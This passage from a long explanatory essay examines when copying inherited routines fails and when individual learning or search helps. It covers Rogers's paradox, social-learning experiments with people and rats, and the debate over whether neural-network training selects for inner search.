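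Let $x$ be the share of copiers. A copier certainly has the correct action if it came from an individual learner and no shock has happened since. The chance of copying an individual learner directly, with no shock in between, is $(1-x)(1-d)$. The chance of copying a copier who had copied an individual learner, with no shock in either generation, is $x(1-x)(1-d)^2$, and so on for longer chains. If a shock has happened somewhere along the chain, the copied action is as likely to be wrong as right, and its average payoff is zero. Adding up all the chains gives a copier's average payoff:

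$$b\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} x^{n-1}(1-x)(1-d)^n = \frac{b(1-x)(1-d)}{1-x(1-d)}.$$

The population settles where this equals $b - k$. Solving for $x$ gives

$$x^* = \frac{k - db}{k(1-d)} \quad \text{if } d < \frac{k}{b},$$

and zero copiers if $d$ is any higher. The threshold has a simple explanation. The first copier in a population of individual learners saves $k$ but loses $db$ on average through out-of-date information, so copying can only get started if $db$ is less than $k$.

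The table shows this for $b = 1$ and $k = 0.4$. Its last column follows from the payoffs, since copiers average 0.6 only if they are right 80 percent of the time.

| Chance of a shock per generation | Share of copiers | Average payoff | People acting correctly, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 0.6 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 0.6 | 93% |
| 0.4 or more | none | 0.6 | 100% |

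The model also reproduces the failure of inherited routines. Suppose everyone is acting correctly when a shock reverses the environment, and the share of copiers, $x$, stays the same for a while. After $n$ generations, a share $1 - x^n$ of people take the new correct action. With 83 percent copiers, only 17 percent of people are right in the first generation, and a majority are not right until the fourth. With 36 percent copiers, 64 percent are right in the first generation and 87 percent in the second. Societies whose environment has long been stable should therefore be slower to drop a routine that no longer works.

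Giuliano and Nunn looked for this pattern in climate records. They estimated how much temperatures varied between 20-year generations from the year 500 to 1900, and found that people now rate tradition as less important in countries whose people's ancestors lived with more variation. A typical difference in climate goes with a difference of about 0.2 points on a six-point scale. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared other parts of the study with its computer code, found several mismatches, and concluded that the relationship was "more nuanced". Giuliano and Nunn (2024), in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, replied that their tables are correct and their conclusions hold under the alternatives, although some estimates for Native Americans weaken considerably when rural residents are excluded. The dispute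 is about how well the prediction fits real societies, not about the algebra behind it.

### Rogers's paradox and the critical copier

The payoff in the table is the same in every row, so the population earns exactly what it would if nobody copied, even though copying is free and most people may do it. This result became known as Rogers's paradox. It arises because individual learners always earn $b - k$, and copiers keep spreading until they earn no more than that. When copying is more common, more people act wrongly, and the losses from their mistakes cancel out the savings in learning costs.

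*Model 18*, a programming tutorial on the evolution of social learning, compares copiers to birds that follow others to food without finding any themselves, because these copiers add no new information to the population. The equality holds only on average. In simulations described in *Rogers' Paradox*, a chapter of a guide to modeling cultural evolution, copiers do well while the environment is stable and badly after each change, so the proportion of copiers varies widely from one generation to the next.

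Rogers thought human culture was plainly useful and wanted to know which features missing from his model made it so. He listed four candidates: copying successful people, favoring useful behaviors, improving on what was copied so that knowledge accumulates instead of decaying as it does in his model, and choosing between copying and learning according to how good the available information is. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson replied that his result is not a paradox if copying only spares people the burden of learning for themselves. According to *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, they showed that copying can raise the average when it also makes people's own learning better. Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths later ran an experiment with people on copying in a changing environment.

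*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) changes the last of Rogers's assumptions. Its critical copier tries what others do first, and learns individually only if the result is unsatisfactory. In the model, this strategy always beats blind copying and usually beats pure individual learning. Once common, it resists replacement by the other two unless copying is very inaccurate or carries a much larger fitness penalty than individual learning, or the environment changes very often.

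Using the numbers above, suppose everyone is a critical copier, $d$ is 0.1, and checking is free and reliable. A shock makes the copied action wrong in only one generation out of 20, and people learn for themselves only in those generations, which lowers their payoff by 0.4. The average payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.98. A single blind copier would get 0.9. If checking lowers the payoff by more than 0.08, a fifth of the reduction from learning from scratch, blind copiers do better than critical ones and start to spread again.

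Checking also requires a reliable signal that something is wrong, and there was none with bitter cassava or nardoo. In such cases a critical copier would keep the bad routine, or drop a good one because part of it seemed pointless. Where the signal is reliable, she needs very little foresight, because she can act on the copied routine, see it fail, and try something else without predicting either result.

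*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to the model. At every step, the simulated AI matches the average knowledge of a population of 1,000 people, and anyone can copy it without penalty. The population ends up no better adapted, on average, than it would be without copying. Withholding the AI whenever people would do better to learn for themselves makes them rely on it less but does not raise average adaptation. Critical copying does raise it, though by less when the environment changes very quickly.

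The average also improves when the AI learns about the world for itself, if it does so accurately and with few resources. An AI that often learns the wrong thing makes things worse unless people check its answers. Collins and colleagues also found that an AI that rarely updates does harm, especially in a fast-changing world. All these results depend on how much new, correct information enters the population. The simulation represents the AI only by its probability of being right, so the AI could equally be a system that searches or one that does not.

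### Copying goals instead of actions

The copiers described so far inherit actions. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman add a *model-based copier*, who inherits a goal and some knowledge of causes, and uses them to work out what to do. In their example, one baker's apprentice memorizes quantities and times. Another learns what the loaf should be like and roughly how yeast and heat produce it, so she can adjust the baking when she moves to a higher altitude.

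The model represents the difference between blind and model-based copying by separating actions from outcomes. One outcome is always good and the other always bad, but the state of the environment determines which action leads to which outcome. A blind copier repeats the action he saw, while a model-based copier notes the outcome that someone achieved and takes whichever action produces it now. Model-based copying has a cost $\lambda$, because it requires understanding the other person's aim and how the environment works.

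Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3, $b$ and $k$ are 1 and 0.4 as before, and nearly everyone is an individual learner. A model-based copier earns 0.7 however often shocks occur, an individual learner earns 0.6, and a blind copier earns $1 - d$. Blind copying is therefore best when $d$, the chance of a shock, is below 0.3, and model-based copying is best above that. Model-based copiers can spread as the environment becomes less stable because frequent shocks drive out the blind copiers, and the individual learners who replace them are good to copy because they have the right goal.

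Roberts-Gaal and Cushman simulated populations of 120 individuals for 5,000 rounds, with one death and one birth per round, and measured the mix of types over the second half. With a penalty of 0.4 for individual learning and 0.3 for model-based copying, copiers, whether blind or model-based, remained common at every level of instability. In the original model, copiers disappear once $d$ reaches 0.4. The share of model-based copiers grew more with instability when the penalty for model-based copying was lower. When that penalty exceeded the one for individual learning, the population went back to a mix of individual learners and blind copiers.

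A model-based copier can still copy the wrong goal. Suppose a baker learned his recipe by rote at sea level and now works in the mountains, where it produces bad bread. An apprentice who understands baking well but takes his loaf as the standard will reliably make equally bad bread. In the model, this happens when a shock comes between an individual learner and a blind copier, and a model-based copier then aims for the blind copier's bad outcome. Her causal knowledge protects her against shocks that come after the person she copied, but not against that person's mistakes. The population therefore needs some individual learners to discover which outcome is good.

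The model-based copier comes closest to searching of all the agents in these models, because it chooses an action by the outcome that action will have. But the model does not show that choosing this way is what makes it succeed, because the 0.3 penalty also covers reliable knowledge of what each action does after the shock. The model therefore combines the benefits of planning and up-to-date information, much as the historical cases do.

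The shocks in this model also change only which outcomes actions lead to. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman point out that if a shock changed what the outcomes were worth, their model-based copiers could not notice or correct for it. Search should have its clearest advantage when goals change, but a planner who takes her goals from other people loses that advantage.

Copying beliefs as well as actions carries another risk. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, simulated foragers who learn which mushrooms are safe to eat. Some copied another forager's choice, and others used another forager's judgment to update their own beliefs. A wrong choice did damage once, but a wrong belief also affected later choices. In simple environments, when foragers could take in only a little information about each mushroom, those who learned from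 others' beliefs did worse than those who ignored everyone else. The rule for which mushrooms were safe never changed, so the simulations don't show how foragers who copy beliefs would cope with new conditions.

### When large changes are rare

In Rogers's model, the population never loses its individual learners as long as shocks keep coming at a steady rate. If individual learners become too rare, the copiers' information goes out of date, individual learning becomes advantageous again, and the individual learners recover. They can only recover if some are left. With a 1 percent chance of a shock per generation, the formula gives 98.5 percent copiers. In a group of 100 people, that leaves one or two individual learners, who could easily die out by chance or during a long calm period when their efforts bring no benefit.

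In 2009, Hal Whitehead and Peter Richerson studied this danger by simulating individuals who reproduce, learn and die in an environment dominated by *red noise*, where most of the variation comes as large, slow and rather rare swings. *Learning, climate and the evolution of cultural capacity* had used an earlier model to show that copying does well in such conditions, while individual learning does better when the environment varies equally over short and long periods. Whitehead and Richerson found that selection could remove all the individual learners during the calm stretches. Behavior then stopped following the environment, and the population could collapse or die out when a large change came.

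In the simulation, a population was less likely to lose all its individual learners when individual learning carried only a small penalty, when the population was large, or when people did not simply follow the majority. A population that did lose them was likely to die out unless its members preferred to copy whoever was doing well. Copying the most successful person you know is a heuristic that sorts behaviors by their results, so nobody has to predict anything, but it requires that somebody is already doing something that suits the new conditions.

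It is doubtful whether any real society ended this way. *Conformists may kill civilizations*, a Nature News article (Jones 2009), mentions the Maya and the Norse settlers of Greenland as possible cases, but the Norse changed their diet greatly over the centuries, so they can hardly have stopped responding to their surroundings.

### What counts as individual learning

These models specify almost nothing about how an individual learner learns. The learner loses some fitness and gets the correct action, sometimes with a chance of failure. *Skill learning and the evolution of social learning mechanisms* notes that most theory in this field describes learning by what it achieves and leaves out the mechanism. Rogers's example of individual learning is a rat that eats an unfamiliar food and waits to see whether it gets sick. Collins and colleagues count as individual learning both exploring the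 world and thinking hard about past observations, although only exploring brings in new information.

Three people could each give up 0.4 to learn the correct action in different ways. One uses search, picturing the result of each option and choosing the better. Another uses trial and error, trying both options and keeping the one that works. The third uses a heuristic, measuring the soil temperature and applying a rule that still holds. All three fit the equations equally well. The models therefore show that someone has to sample the new environment, or the population will keep following a routine that no longer works, but they don't show that anyone has to search internally.

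A defender of search could reply that search makes learning feasible. Trying both of two actions is easy, but blind trial among a million possible designs would take more effort than the right one is worth. The model can represent this argument as a lower $k$. If $k$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while $d$ stays at 0.1, everyone's payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the share of copiers falls from 83 to 56 percent. In Rogers's version, easier individual learning raises the average payoff, while a higher chance of copying someone successfully does not. But a thermometer, a patient teacher or a better rule of thumb could lower $k$ just as well as skill at planning.

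## Experiments with people and animals

Experimenters have much of the control that modelers have, but they can observe the habits of real learners, which modelers have to assume. Some experiments follow a practice as it passes between people, and others test how a single person or rat responds to a change.

### Copying when the world flips

Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022), in *The experimental evolution of human culture*, put people into a version of Rogers's model. They recruited 4,800 participants online and ran 180 simulated populations, each with 40 generations of 40 members. Participants had to name the color of a simulated world, which was either blue or yellow and switched every ten generations. Individual learners saw 80 dots for one second, 52 of them in the correct color. In pilot tests, people judged such displays correctly more than 95 percent of the time. Copiers saw only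 earlier participants' answers. A simulated gene determined whether a participant learned individually or copied, and participants with higher fitness passed on more copies of their gene.

An individual learner's fitness was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Copiers avoided the penalty for looking at the dots, so they got 1.69 when right and 0.09 when wrong. If a share $p$ of copiers are right, their average fitness is

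$$1.69p + 0.09(1-p) = 0.09 + 1.6p.$$

The table applies this formula to the accuracy that Morgan and colleagues measured at the end of a stable period and right after a flip. In the last two rows, copiers could also pay to see the dots, and the accuracy and fitness figures include only those who chose not to.

| What copiers saw | Accuracy, before and after a flip | Copiers' average fitness, before and after | Fall in copiers' share of the population |
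|---|---|---|---|
| One person's answer | 70% → 29% | 1.21 → 0.55 | 16 points |
| The last generation's answers | 90% → 11% | 1.53 → 0.27 | 46 points |
| The last three generations' answers | 89% → 11% | 1.51 → 0.27 | 46 points |
| The last generation's answers, with the option to check | 93% → 19% | 1.58 → 0.39 | 34 points |
| The last three generations' answers, with the option to check | 93% → 21% | 1.58 → 0.43 | 36 points |

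More information about other people made the failure worse. Most copiers who saw a whole generation's answers were strongly conformist. If 70 percent of the earlier answers were blue, they chose blue much more than 70 percent of the time. This worked well while the world was stable, but right after a flip the majority still favored the old color, and nearly all of these copiers followed it. Copiers who saw only one person's answer did worse in stable periods, so copying spread less and more individual learners remained when the flip came. The experimenters had warned everyone except this last group that the world could change, but the warning did not prevent the worse failures.

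The option to check helped, but 40 percent of the participants who had it never used it. In the generation that first met the changed world, the typical participant checked only 1 or 2 percent of the time, because the majority was nearly unanimous and participants saw no sign that anything was wrong. One generation later, the individual learners' answers had made the majority less unanimous, and checking rose to as much as 15 percent. Not checking was often sensible. A right answer earned 1 point and each look at the dots deducted 0.15, so a participant who was already right 93 percent of the time could gain at most 0.07 points on average from looking, before the deduction.

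Some copiers adapted without looking at the dots. When they could see three generations' answers, some sided with a growing minority, and these choices against the majority peaked at 22 or 23 percent two generations after a flip. Joining a growing minority is a heuristic that works in changed conditions as long as someone else supplies new information. The experiment is good evidence that people who copy can go badly wrong when conditions change, and that new information helps them recover. It provides little evidence about search, because choosing between two colors requires no planning.

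### A wheel that improves over generations

Real techniques have many parts, and people can improve them gradually. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment in which participants in Lille tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-meter track. The wheel had four spokes with a movable weight on each. Each participant had five attempts, then passed the last two designs and their speeds to the next person in a chain of five. Afterwards, participants predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

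Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the axle make it easier to spin, and a well-placed center of mass gives it a better start. The average speed on a participant's last attempt rose from 124 meters an hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, and the best possible wheel reached about 154. The average score for understanding barely changed, from 4.6 out of 10 to 4.5. In a second set of chains, participants could also pass on a written theory, and their wheels improved no faster.

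Derex and his colleagues concluded that a technology can improve without anyone understanding it better. But even early participants tended to place the weights where they would help the wheel start, so some rough intuition was narrowing the designs they tried.

Researchers in Lyon had been arguing the opposite. In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud suggested that theories of technological culture had concentrated on social skills such as teaching and imitation and neglected *technical reasoning*, the ability to reason about physical objects. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a later paper from their team, describes a possible flaw in the Lille test. Each question offered "no difference" as an answer that was always wrong. Participants who assumed that the three answers were about equally common would have lost about a third of the points from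 that assumption alone. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again became faster. Scores on the prediction test had no clear relation to wheel speed, but participants with faster wheels wrote better theories of how the wheel worked. Högberg and colleagues argue that the prediction test measured the wrong skill, because participants practiced building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. They also doubt that such experiments can reveal how people think, because speed is only a result.

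Understanding may well grow as a wheel improves, but this doesn't show whether understanding caused the improvement, since people also learn about a wheel by building it. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports that wheels continued to improve when participants passed on only partial or degraded information, which suggests that participants could fill in some of the missing information.

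A more direct test is to remove what people might understand about the task. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex did this with 900 participants, again in chains of five. One group adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Another adjusted four abstract sliders that produced exactly the same payoffs as the wheel. A third group also used sliders, but the experimenters had shuffled the payoffs among the 20,736 possible settings. Each setting always earned the same amount, but its payoff gave no clue about the payoffs of neighboring settings.

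Payoffs rose over the generations in all three groups. In the shuffled version, where reasoning could not help, they rose by about 1.3 pence per generation, out of a maximum of 40 pence per trial. The chain improved because people kept settings that happened to do well. Where the settings had a learnable pattern, participants earned about 11 pence more on average. Part of this gap was a head start, because people tended to set all the sliders at equal distances, which is safe for a wheel. After Saral and colleagues changed the task to remove this advantage, the gap fell to about 4 pence and came mostly from the first three generations. The best settings then lay among many that stopped the wheel, and a rough idea of what helped was no longer enough to find them.

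People who saw the wheel did no better than people who used abstract sliders with the same payoffs. Physical insight therefore added little in this task, though noticing patterns helped. Noticing patterns doesn't require search, since someone who earns more after moving a slider outward can follow a heuristic and move it further without imagining alternative settings. The chains with shuffled sliders provide the clearest evidence for search spread across generations, but they also show its limit, because they stayed well behind the chains in which people had a pattern to learn.

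### Inherited solutions on an altered task

A finished wheel design is an inherited routine for one slope, one set of weights and one goal. The argument about search concerns what happens when any of these changes. Saral and colleagues changed the weights and the goal in their second experiment, where one weight was twice as heavy as the others and participants had to make the wheel roll as slowly as possible without stopping. But they recruited new people for new chains, so nobody carried a design from the old task to the new one. The Lille and Gothenburg experiments kept the same wheel and the same goal throughout.

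A much older experiment came closer. In 1908 the psychologist Charles Judd had schoolboys throw darts at a target under water. Light bends at the surface, so the target isn't where it appears to be. Judd explained this to only one of two groups. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* reports that the explanation made no significant difference at first, but that the boys who had heard it did considerably better once the water's depth changed. Both groups could learn by practice how far to correct their aim, but that correction no longer worked at the new depth.

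Judd's result fits what we would expect from the model-based copier, that knowledge of causes helps mainly after a change. It also suggests that experiments on a fixed task, including most of the wheel experiments, may underestimate how much understanding helps. But the boys threw more than one dart at the new depth. Those with the explanation may have worked out the new correction in advance, or may have learned faster from their misses because they knew what to look for.

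An inherited explanation can also hold people back. In Lille, participants who received a theory about how easily the wheel spins understood that part better than people who received no theory, but understood the effect of the center of mass less well. Those who received a theory about the center of mass showed the reverse. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with the same kind of wheel, in which people received theories that ranged from accurate to misleading. Accurate and misleading theories both narrowed what people tried. A theory should therefore help with a change it covers, as Judd's did, but may make other changes harder to notice.

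### Solutions that look right

Selection across generations can also settle on poor solutions, even when the environment has not changed. Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, had 1,000 participants design virtual arrowheads in chains of ten. Each person briefly saw an inherited arrowhead, redrew it from memory, and then had four attempts to improve its score. Another 250 people only redrew arrowheads, with no score to guide them, and their drawings drifted toward a shape people found natural, about 103 pixels wide and 108 long.

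Thompson and Griffiths predicted that chains would stop at a compromise between the natural shape $\mu$ and the best shape $\theta^*$:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \mu + \beta(\theta^* - \mu).$$

This happens because each generation moves the design in two directions. Experimenting moves it a fraction $a$ of the way toward the best shape, and imperfect memory moves it a fraction $\lambda$ of the way back toward the natural one. The design stops changing when these movements cancel out, at $\beta = a/(a+\lambda)$. People who remember accurately have a small $\lambda$, so their chains end near the best shape.

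In the experiment, $\beta$ was about a third, so when the best arrowhead was 75 pixels wide, the formula gives a final width of about 94 pixels. Average scores were 950 when the best shape was close to the natural one and 856 when it was furthest away. The landscape had a single smooth peak, which should be easy to find, so the pull of familiar shapes was enough to keep people from reaching it.

In *The emergence and cultural persistence of ineffective solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues studied practices that are costly and useless. Their 480 participants fed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow and red nutrients that cost 2, 6 and 10 points. Any nutrient worked on any plant and a second dose did nothing, so the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient. Half the participants had only gray plants, while the other half had colored ones. Many in the second group matched the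 nutrients to the plants' colors, giving red to a red plant and a mixture of red and blue to a purple one.

Over four generations, the chains with gray plants improved by about 17 points per generation, while those with colored plants did not improve significantly. Participants in both groups usually copied the highest scorer of the previous generation, 72 percent of the time with gray plants and 78 percent with colored ones. But participants with gray plants tried more varied solutions, 77 percent of which were unique, compared with 52 percent for colored plants. Copying the best performer can't remove a useless step if everyone in the previous generation included it.

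The feedback was also noisy. Full matching wasted roughly 80 points, about a tenth of the best solution's average score of 774. But the output of nine fed plants could range from 540 to 900 by luck alone, so a wasteful solution often scored higher than an efficient one. The chains with gray plants overcame the same noise because their members tried more things.

Participants who matched colors may have been reasoning from a belief that like affects like. If so, they chose by predicting results, as search requires, but their predictions were wrong. The cassava cooks had a long procedure in which some steps seemed unnecessary, but all of them were needed. People cannot tell useful steps from useless ones by reasoning or copying unless someone tries leaving steps out and can see what difference it makes.

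### Habits and goals in rats

Experiments on animals make it easier to separate what an individual knows from how it chooses. Psychologists use a standard test called *outcome devaluation* to find out whether an animal acts with the result in mind. A rat first learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter then takes the lever away, lets the rat eat some pellets, and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few pairings, the rat no longer wants the pellets. The experimenter then returns the lever, but pressing it now delivers nothing.

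The test withholds pellets because the rat could otherwise learn from each one that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Without them, it can press less only by combining two things it learned separately: the lever produces pellets, and pellets are now bad. If the rat instead acts on a stored value for pressing, nothing has lowered that value before the test, so it should start out pressing as before. Psychologists call the first kind of behavior *goal-directed* and the second a *habit*.

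In experiments that Christopher Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 pellets before the devaluation cut back their pressing, while rats that had earned 500 continued to press about as much as rats whose pellets had never made them ill. Long practice had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit. Researchers have had trouble producing the same switch in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training did not make people's choices more habitual.

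Devaluation changes the goal without changing causes and effects. Search should have its clearest advantage in this kind of test, and the moderately trained rats pass a small version of it. Passing takes little search, because a rat only has to remember that the lever produces pellets. It doesn't have to look several steps ahead or compare many plans.

### Stored predictions

Between habit and full planning there is a third way of choosing. Peter Dayan described it in 1993 as a method for machine learning and called it the *successor representation*. Instead of storing how good a situation is, the learner stores where it usually leads. Let $M(s,s')$ be how often the learner expects to visit $s'$ after starting in $s$, with distant visits counting for less, and let $R(s')$ be the present reward there. The value of being in $s$ is then

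$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

If the rewards change, the learner puts the new ones into the formula and gets the right values without retracing the path. But if the path changes, the stored predictions are out of date, and the values stay wrong until the learner travels the new path or revises the predictions in some other way.

Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested for this pattern in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). Participants first learned two sequences, 1 → 3 → 5 and 2 → 4 → 6. Suppose that 5 gives a reward of 10 and 6 gives a reward of 1, so it is better to start at 1. Participants next started at 3 or 4 and discovered a change. In some tasks the rewards had swapped, so that 5 gave 1 and 6 gave 10. In others the links had swapped, so that 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5. Participants then had to say whether they preferred to start at 1 or 2, without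 having gone through either full sequence again. In both cases the right answer had changed from 1 to 2.

| Way of choosing | After the rewards swap | After the links swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Still prefers 1 | Still prefers 1 |
| Stored predictions | Switches to 2 | Still prefers 1 |
| Working it out from a full world model | Switches to 2 | Switches to 2 |
| People in the experiment | Switched more readily | Switched less readily |

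Under the stored predictions, a person who starts at 1 ends up at 5. After the rewards are swapped, these predictions give $V(1) = 1$ and $V(2) = 10$, which are correct. After the links are swapped, they still give $V(1) = 10$, although a person who starts at 1 now ends up at 6 and earns 1.

People adapted to both changes, but they adapted better when the rewards had changed. If they had relied only on stored values, they would have failed to adapt to either change. If they had planned fully, they should have adapted equally well to both, unless new links are harder to learn than new rewards. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people use both stored predictions and a more flexible process. That process could be planning at the moment of choice, or mental replay beforehand, in which a person combines old and new experiences to update the predictions.

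The result weakens one test for search, because a learner can adapt at once to a new goal by using stored predictions instead of planning. On a broad definition, this learner is still searching, since it compares options by their predicted results, but it only looks up results it has already stored. Its predictions describe where its usual behavior leads, so someone who has always turned left at the bakery has none about the street on the right. If the new goal is on that street, they need a map or have to explore. Harder tests of search should therefore use goals that require unfamiliar routes, or tell the learner about a change in cause and effect that it has not yet experienced.

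### The water jars

People who can search sometimes don't. The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. A participant has three jars, A, B and C, and must measure out a given amount. In one puzzle the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, pour off enough to fill A once, and then fill C twice:

$$127 - 21 - 2 \times 3 = 100.$$

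Luchins gave people several puzzles in a row that they could solve by this routine, B − A − 2C. He then gave them some that also had a shorter solution. For example, with jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18, both the routine and A + C work. Finally, he gave them a puzzle with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The routine fails on this one, giving $76 - 28 - 6 = 42$, while A − C gives $28 - 3 = 25$.

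In the figures that textbooks usually report, 64 percent of the people who had practiced the routine failed to solve this last puzzle, compared with 5 percent of those who had not. On the puzzles with two solutions, 83 percent of the practiced group used the long routine, while fewer than 1 percent of the others did.

Both groups had the same jars, target and arithmetic, so a lack of information can't explain the difference, although it can in most of the historical cases. The failure was also easy to notice, because the routine gave 42 instead of 25. There are only 27 ways to combine the jars by adding or subtracting each at most once, and the solution, A − C, is one of them. The practiced group could presumably have found it, since nearly everyone in the other group did.

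This is some of the best evidence that following a routine can itself cause failure where a fresh attempt would succeed. It doesn't establish that the successful group searched, because A − C is about the simplest thing to try, and a person with the heuristic "try one subtraction first" would find it without comparing any plans. It does show that failure under new conditions is poor evidence that someone can't search, because the same people might have solved the puzzle if they had met it first.

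## Theoretical arguments for and against search inside learned systems

Experimenters have to infer from behavior whether a system searched. Some theorists instead ask what kind of training would produce a system that searches. Others try to prove that any system able to cope with enough new goals or conditions must contain certain knowledge.

### Search and the variety of situations

Hubinger and colleagues start from the idea that performing well in an environment takes some minimum amount of selection among possible policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do. They measure selection in bits, each of which halves the remaining possibilities, so 10 bits pick out one policy from 1,024. Training can do the selection in advance by adjusting the system until its rules are good, or the trained system can do it while running by searching for a good action in the situation it faces.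 In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules give perfect play, so the trained system doesn't need to search. In a more varied environment, training has to divide its selection among many more situations.

Their formula compares the two options. Let $N$ be the number of different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Let $P$ be all the selecting that training can do, in bits, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The trained system does $x$ bits of search in each situation it meets, and training has to use $f(x)$ bits to build a system capable of that much search. The rest, $P - f(x)$, goes into ready-made rules and has to be divided among the $N$ situations. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the $x$ that gives each situation the largest total:

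$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

The last term isn't divided by $N$, because the same ability to search is available in every situation.

They do not specify $f$. As an illustration, suppose $f(x) = x^2$, so that each extra bit of search takes more training than the one before, and let $P$ be 10,000. The best $x$ is then $N/2$, up to a maximum of 100, because $f(100)$ uses all 10,000 bits.

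| Situations ($N$) | Bits per situation from ready-made rules | Bits per situation from search | Total | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

A system without search would do almost as well with 10 situations, but would have a tenth as many bits with 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and note that the computing power of the running system also limits $x$. If the system in the last row could do only 20 bits of search, its total would be 29.6 bits, and about two thirds of that would still come from search.

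The shape of $f$ matters more. Suppose a search procedure is useless until most of it is in place, so that any search takes 9,000 bits of training, plus $x^2$ as before. With 100 situations, a system without search still gets 100 bits per situation, while one with search gets at most 32. The system with search does better only above about 316 situations. Even then, training might not find it, because the usual methods change a network in small steps that each improve its score. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such methods can miss an algorithm that helps only once a large part of it is in place.

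### How different the situations really are

The formula also assumes that every situation needs an entirely separate policy. Hubinger and colleagues admit that $N$ is vague, since the same environment can be divided into more or fewer situations. A thousand springs in the lower valley differ in rainfall, temperature and the date of the last frost, but "sow when the tree flowers" works in nearly all of them. If 1,000 situations fall into 10 groups, each served by one policy, the effective $N$ is 10. The formula then gives 5 bits of search out of about 1,002, instead of 100 out of 100.

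A raw count of possible chess positions greatly overstates how many separate ideas a master needs, because most of those positions never come up and the ones that do have a lot in common. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, describes how masters remember positions from real games better than novices do because they see familiar groups of pieces as single units. The advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Each heuristic covers more situations when they share structure like this, and two people can reach very different values of $N$ for the same game.

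Another assumption is that $f(x)$ stays the same however varied the environment is. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that search is a general method that works much the same way everywhere. In an online discussion of their paper, a critic strongly disagreed, arguing that efficient search relies on knowledge of the particular problem, which training must also supply. For example, finding the longest route through a road network is extremely hard in general but easy if every road is one-way and no route ever loops back, so a searcher does much better if it knows which kind of network it is in. One of the paper's authors conceded that $f$ would vary somewhat, but expected environments to differ mainly in how much search they require. If the critic is right, $f$ grows with $N$ and search gains less from variety than the table suggests.

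### Short programs and limited computing

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument could apply even in an environment with a single situation. Training tends to favor simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a very short description of complicated behavior. Listing the route through a maze with 50,000 left-or-right turns takes 50,000 bits, but a program that finds a path through any maze might fit into a thousand characters, or 8,000 bits. If training favors the shorter description strongly enough, it could produce a general maze solver from practice in only one maze.

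In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, the post that began the online exchange about culture and search, Vendrov (2022) replied that short programs can need absurd amounts of computation. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort a list of ten items. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is more valuable than the computer's.

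A neural network has different limits, namely a fixed number of steps, operations and places to store intermediate results. Training adjusts the network's weights to get the best performance within those limits. In Vendrov's example, the network can take 50 successive steps, each with up to 100 million multiplications and additions. A search has to fit within the same limits, and the computation and storage it uses are unavailable for a better rule.

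*Searching for Search* describes two further obstacles to search in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Information passes through a transformer's layers once per run, so a single run can't contain a search that needs more successive steps than the layers allow. The layers also don't share parameters. A network that has to evaluate ten moves one after another must therefore learn the evaluation ten times, and search loses much of the brevity that was supposed to favor it. Both obstacles are much weaker when a model searches by writing out its reasoning, because the same network then runs many times.

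Vendrov allows that search might still develop where a heuristic has few regularities to use, as in randomly generated mazes. Consistent with this, researchers later found plans inside a network trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Vendrov also thinks human evolution is a poor guide to neural networks, because genes have to specify a brain in very little space, which favors compact methods such as search. Hubinger and colleagues had made a similar point about genes, and they also expected a penalty on running time to make search less likely. The two sides therefore agree on much of what makes search more or less likely.

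The two sides disagree about whether ordinary training favors policies with short descriptions. Those who think it does argue that a compact policy depends on relatively few of the network's parameters. The remaining parameters can take almost any value, so a very large number of settings produce the same behavior, and training is likely to end up at one of them. Vendrov replied that training favors functions with a small norm, a mathematical measure of size, which is a different property from having a short description. Vendrov accepted that the answer would depend on whether the two properties favor much the same solutions in practice. Neither side had shown whether they do.

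### Search without listing the options

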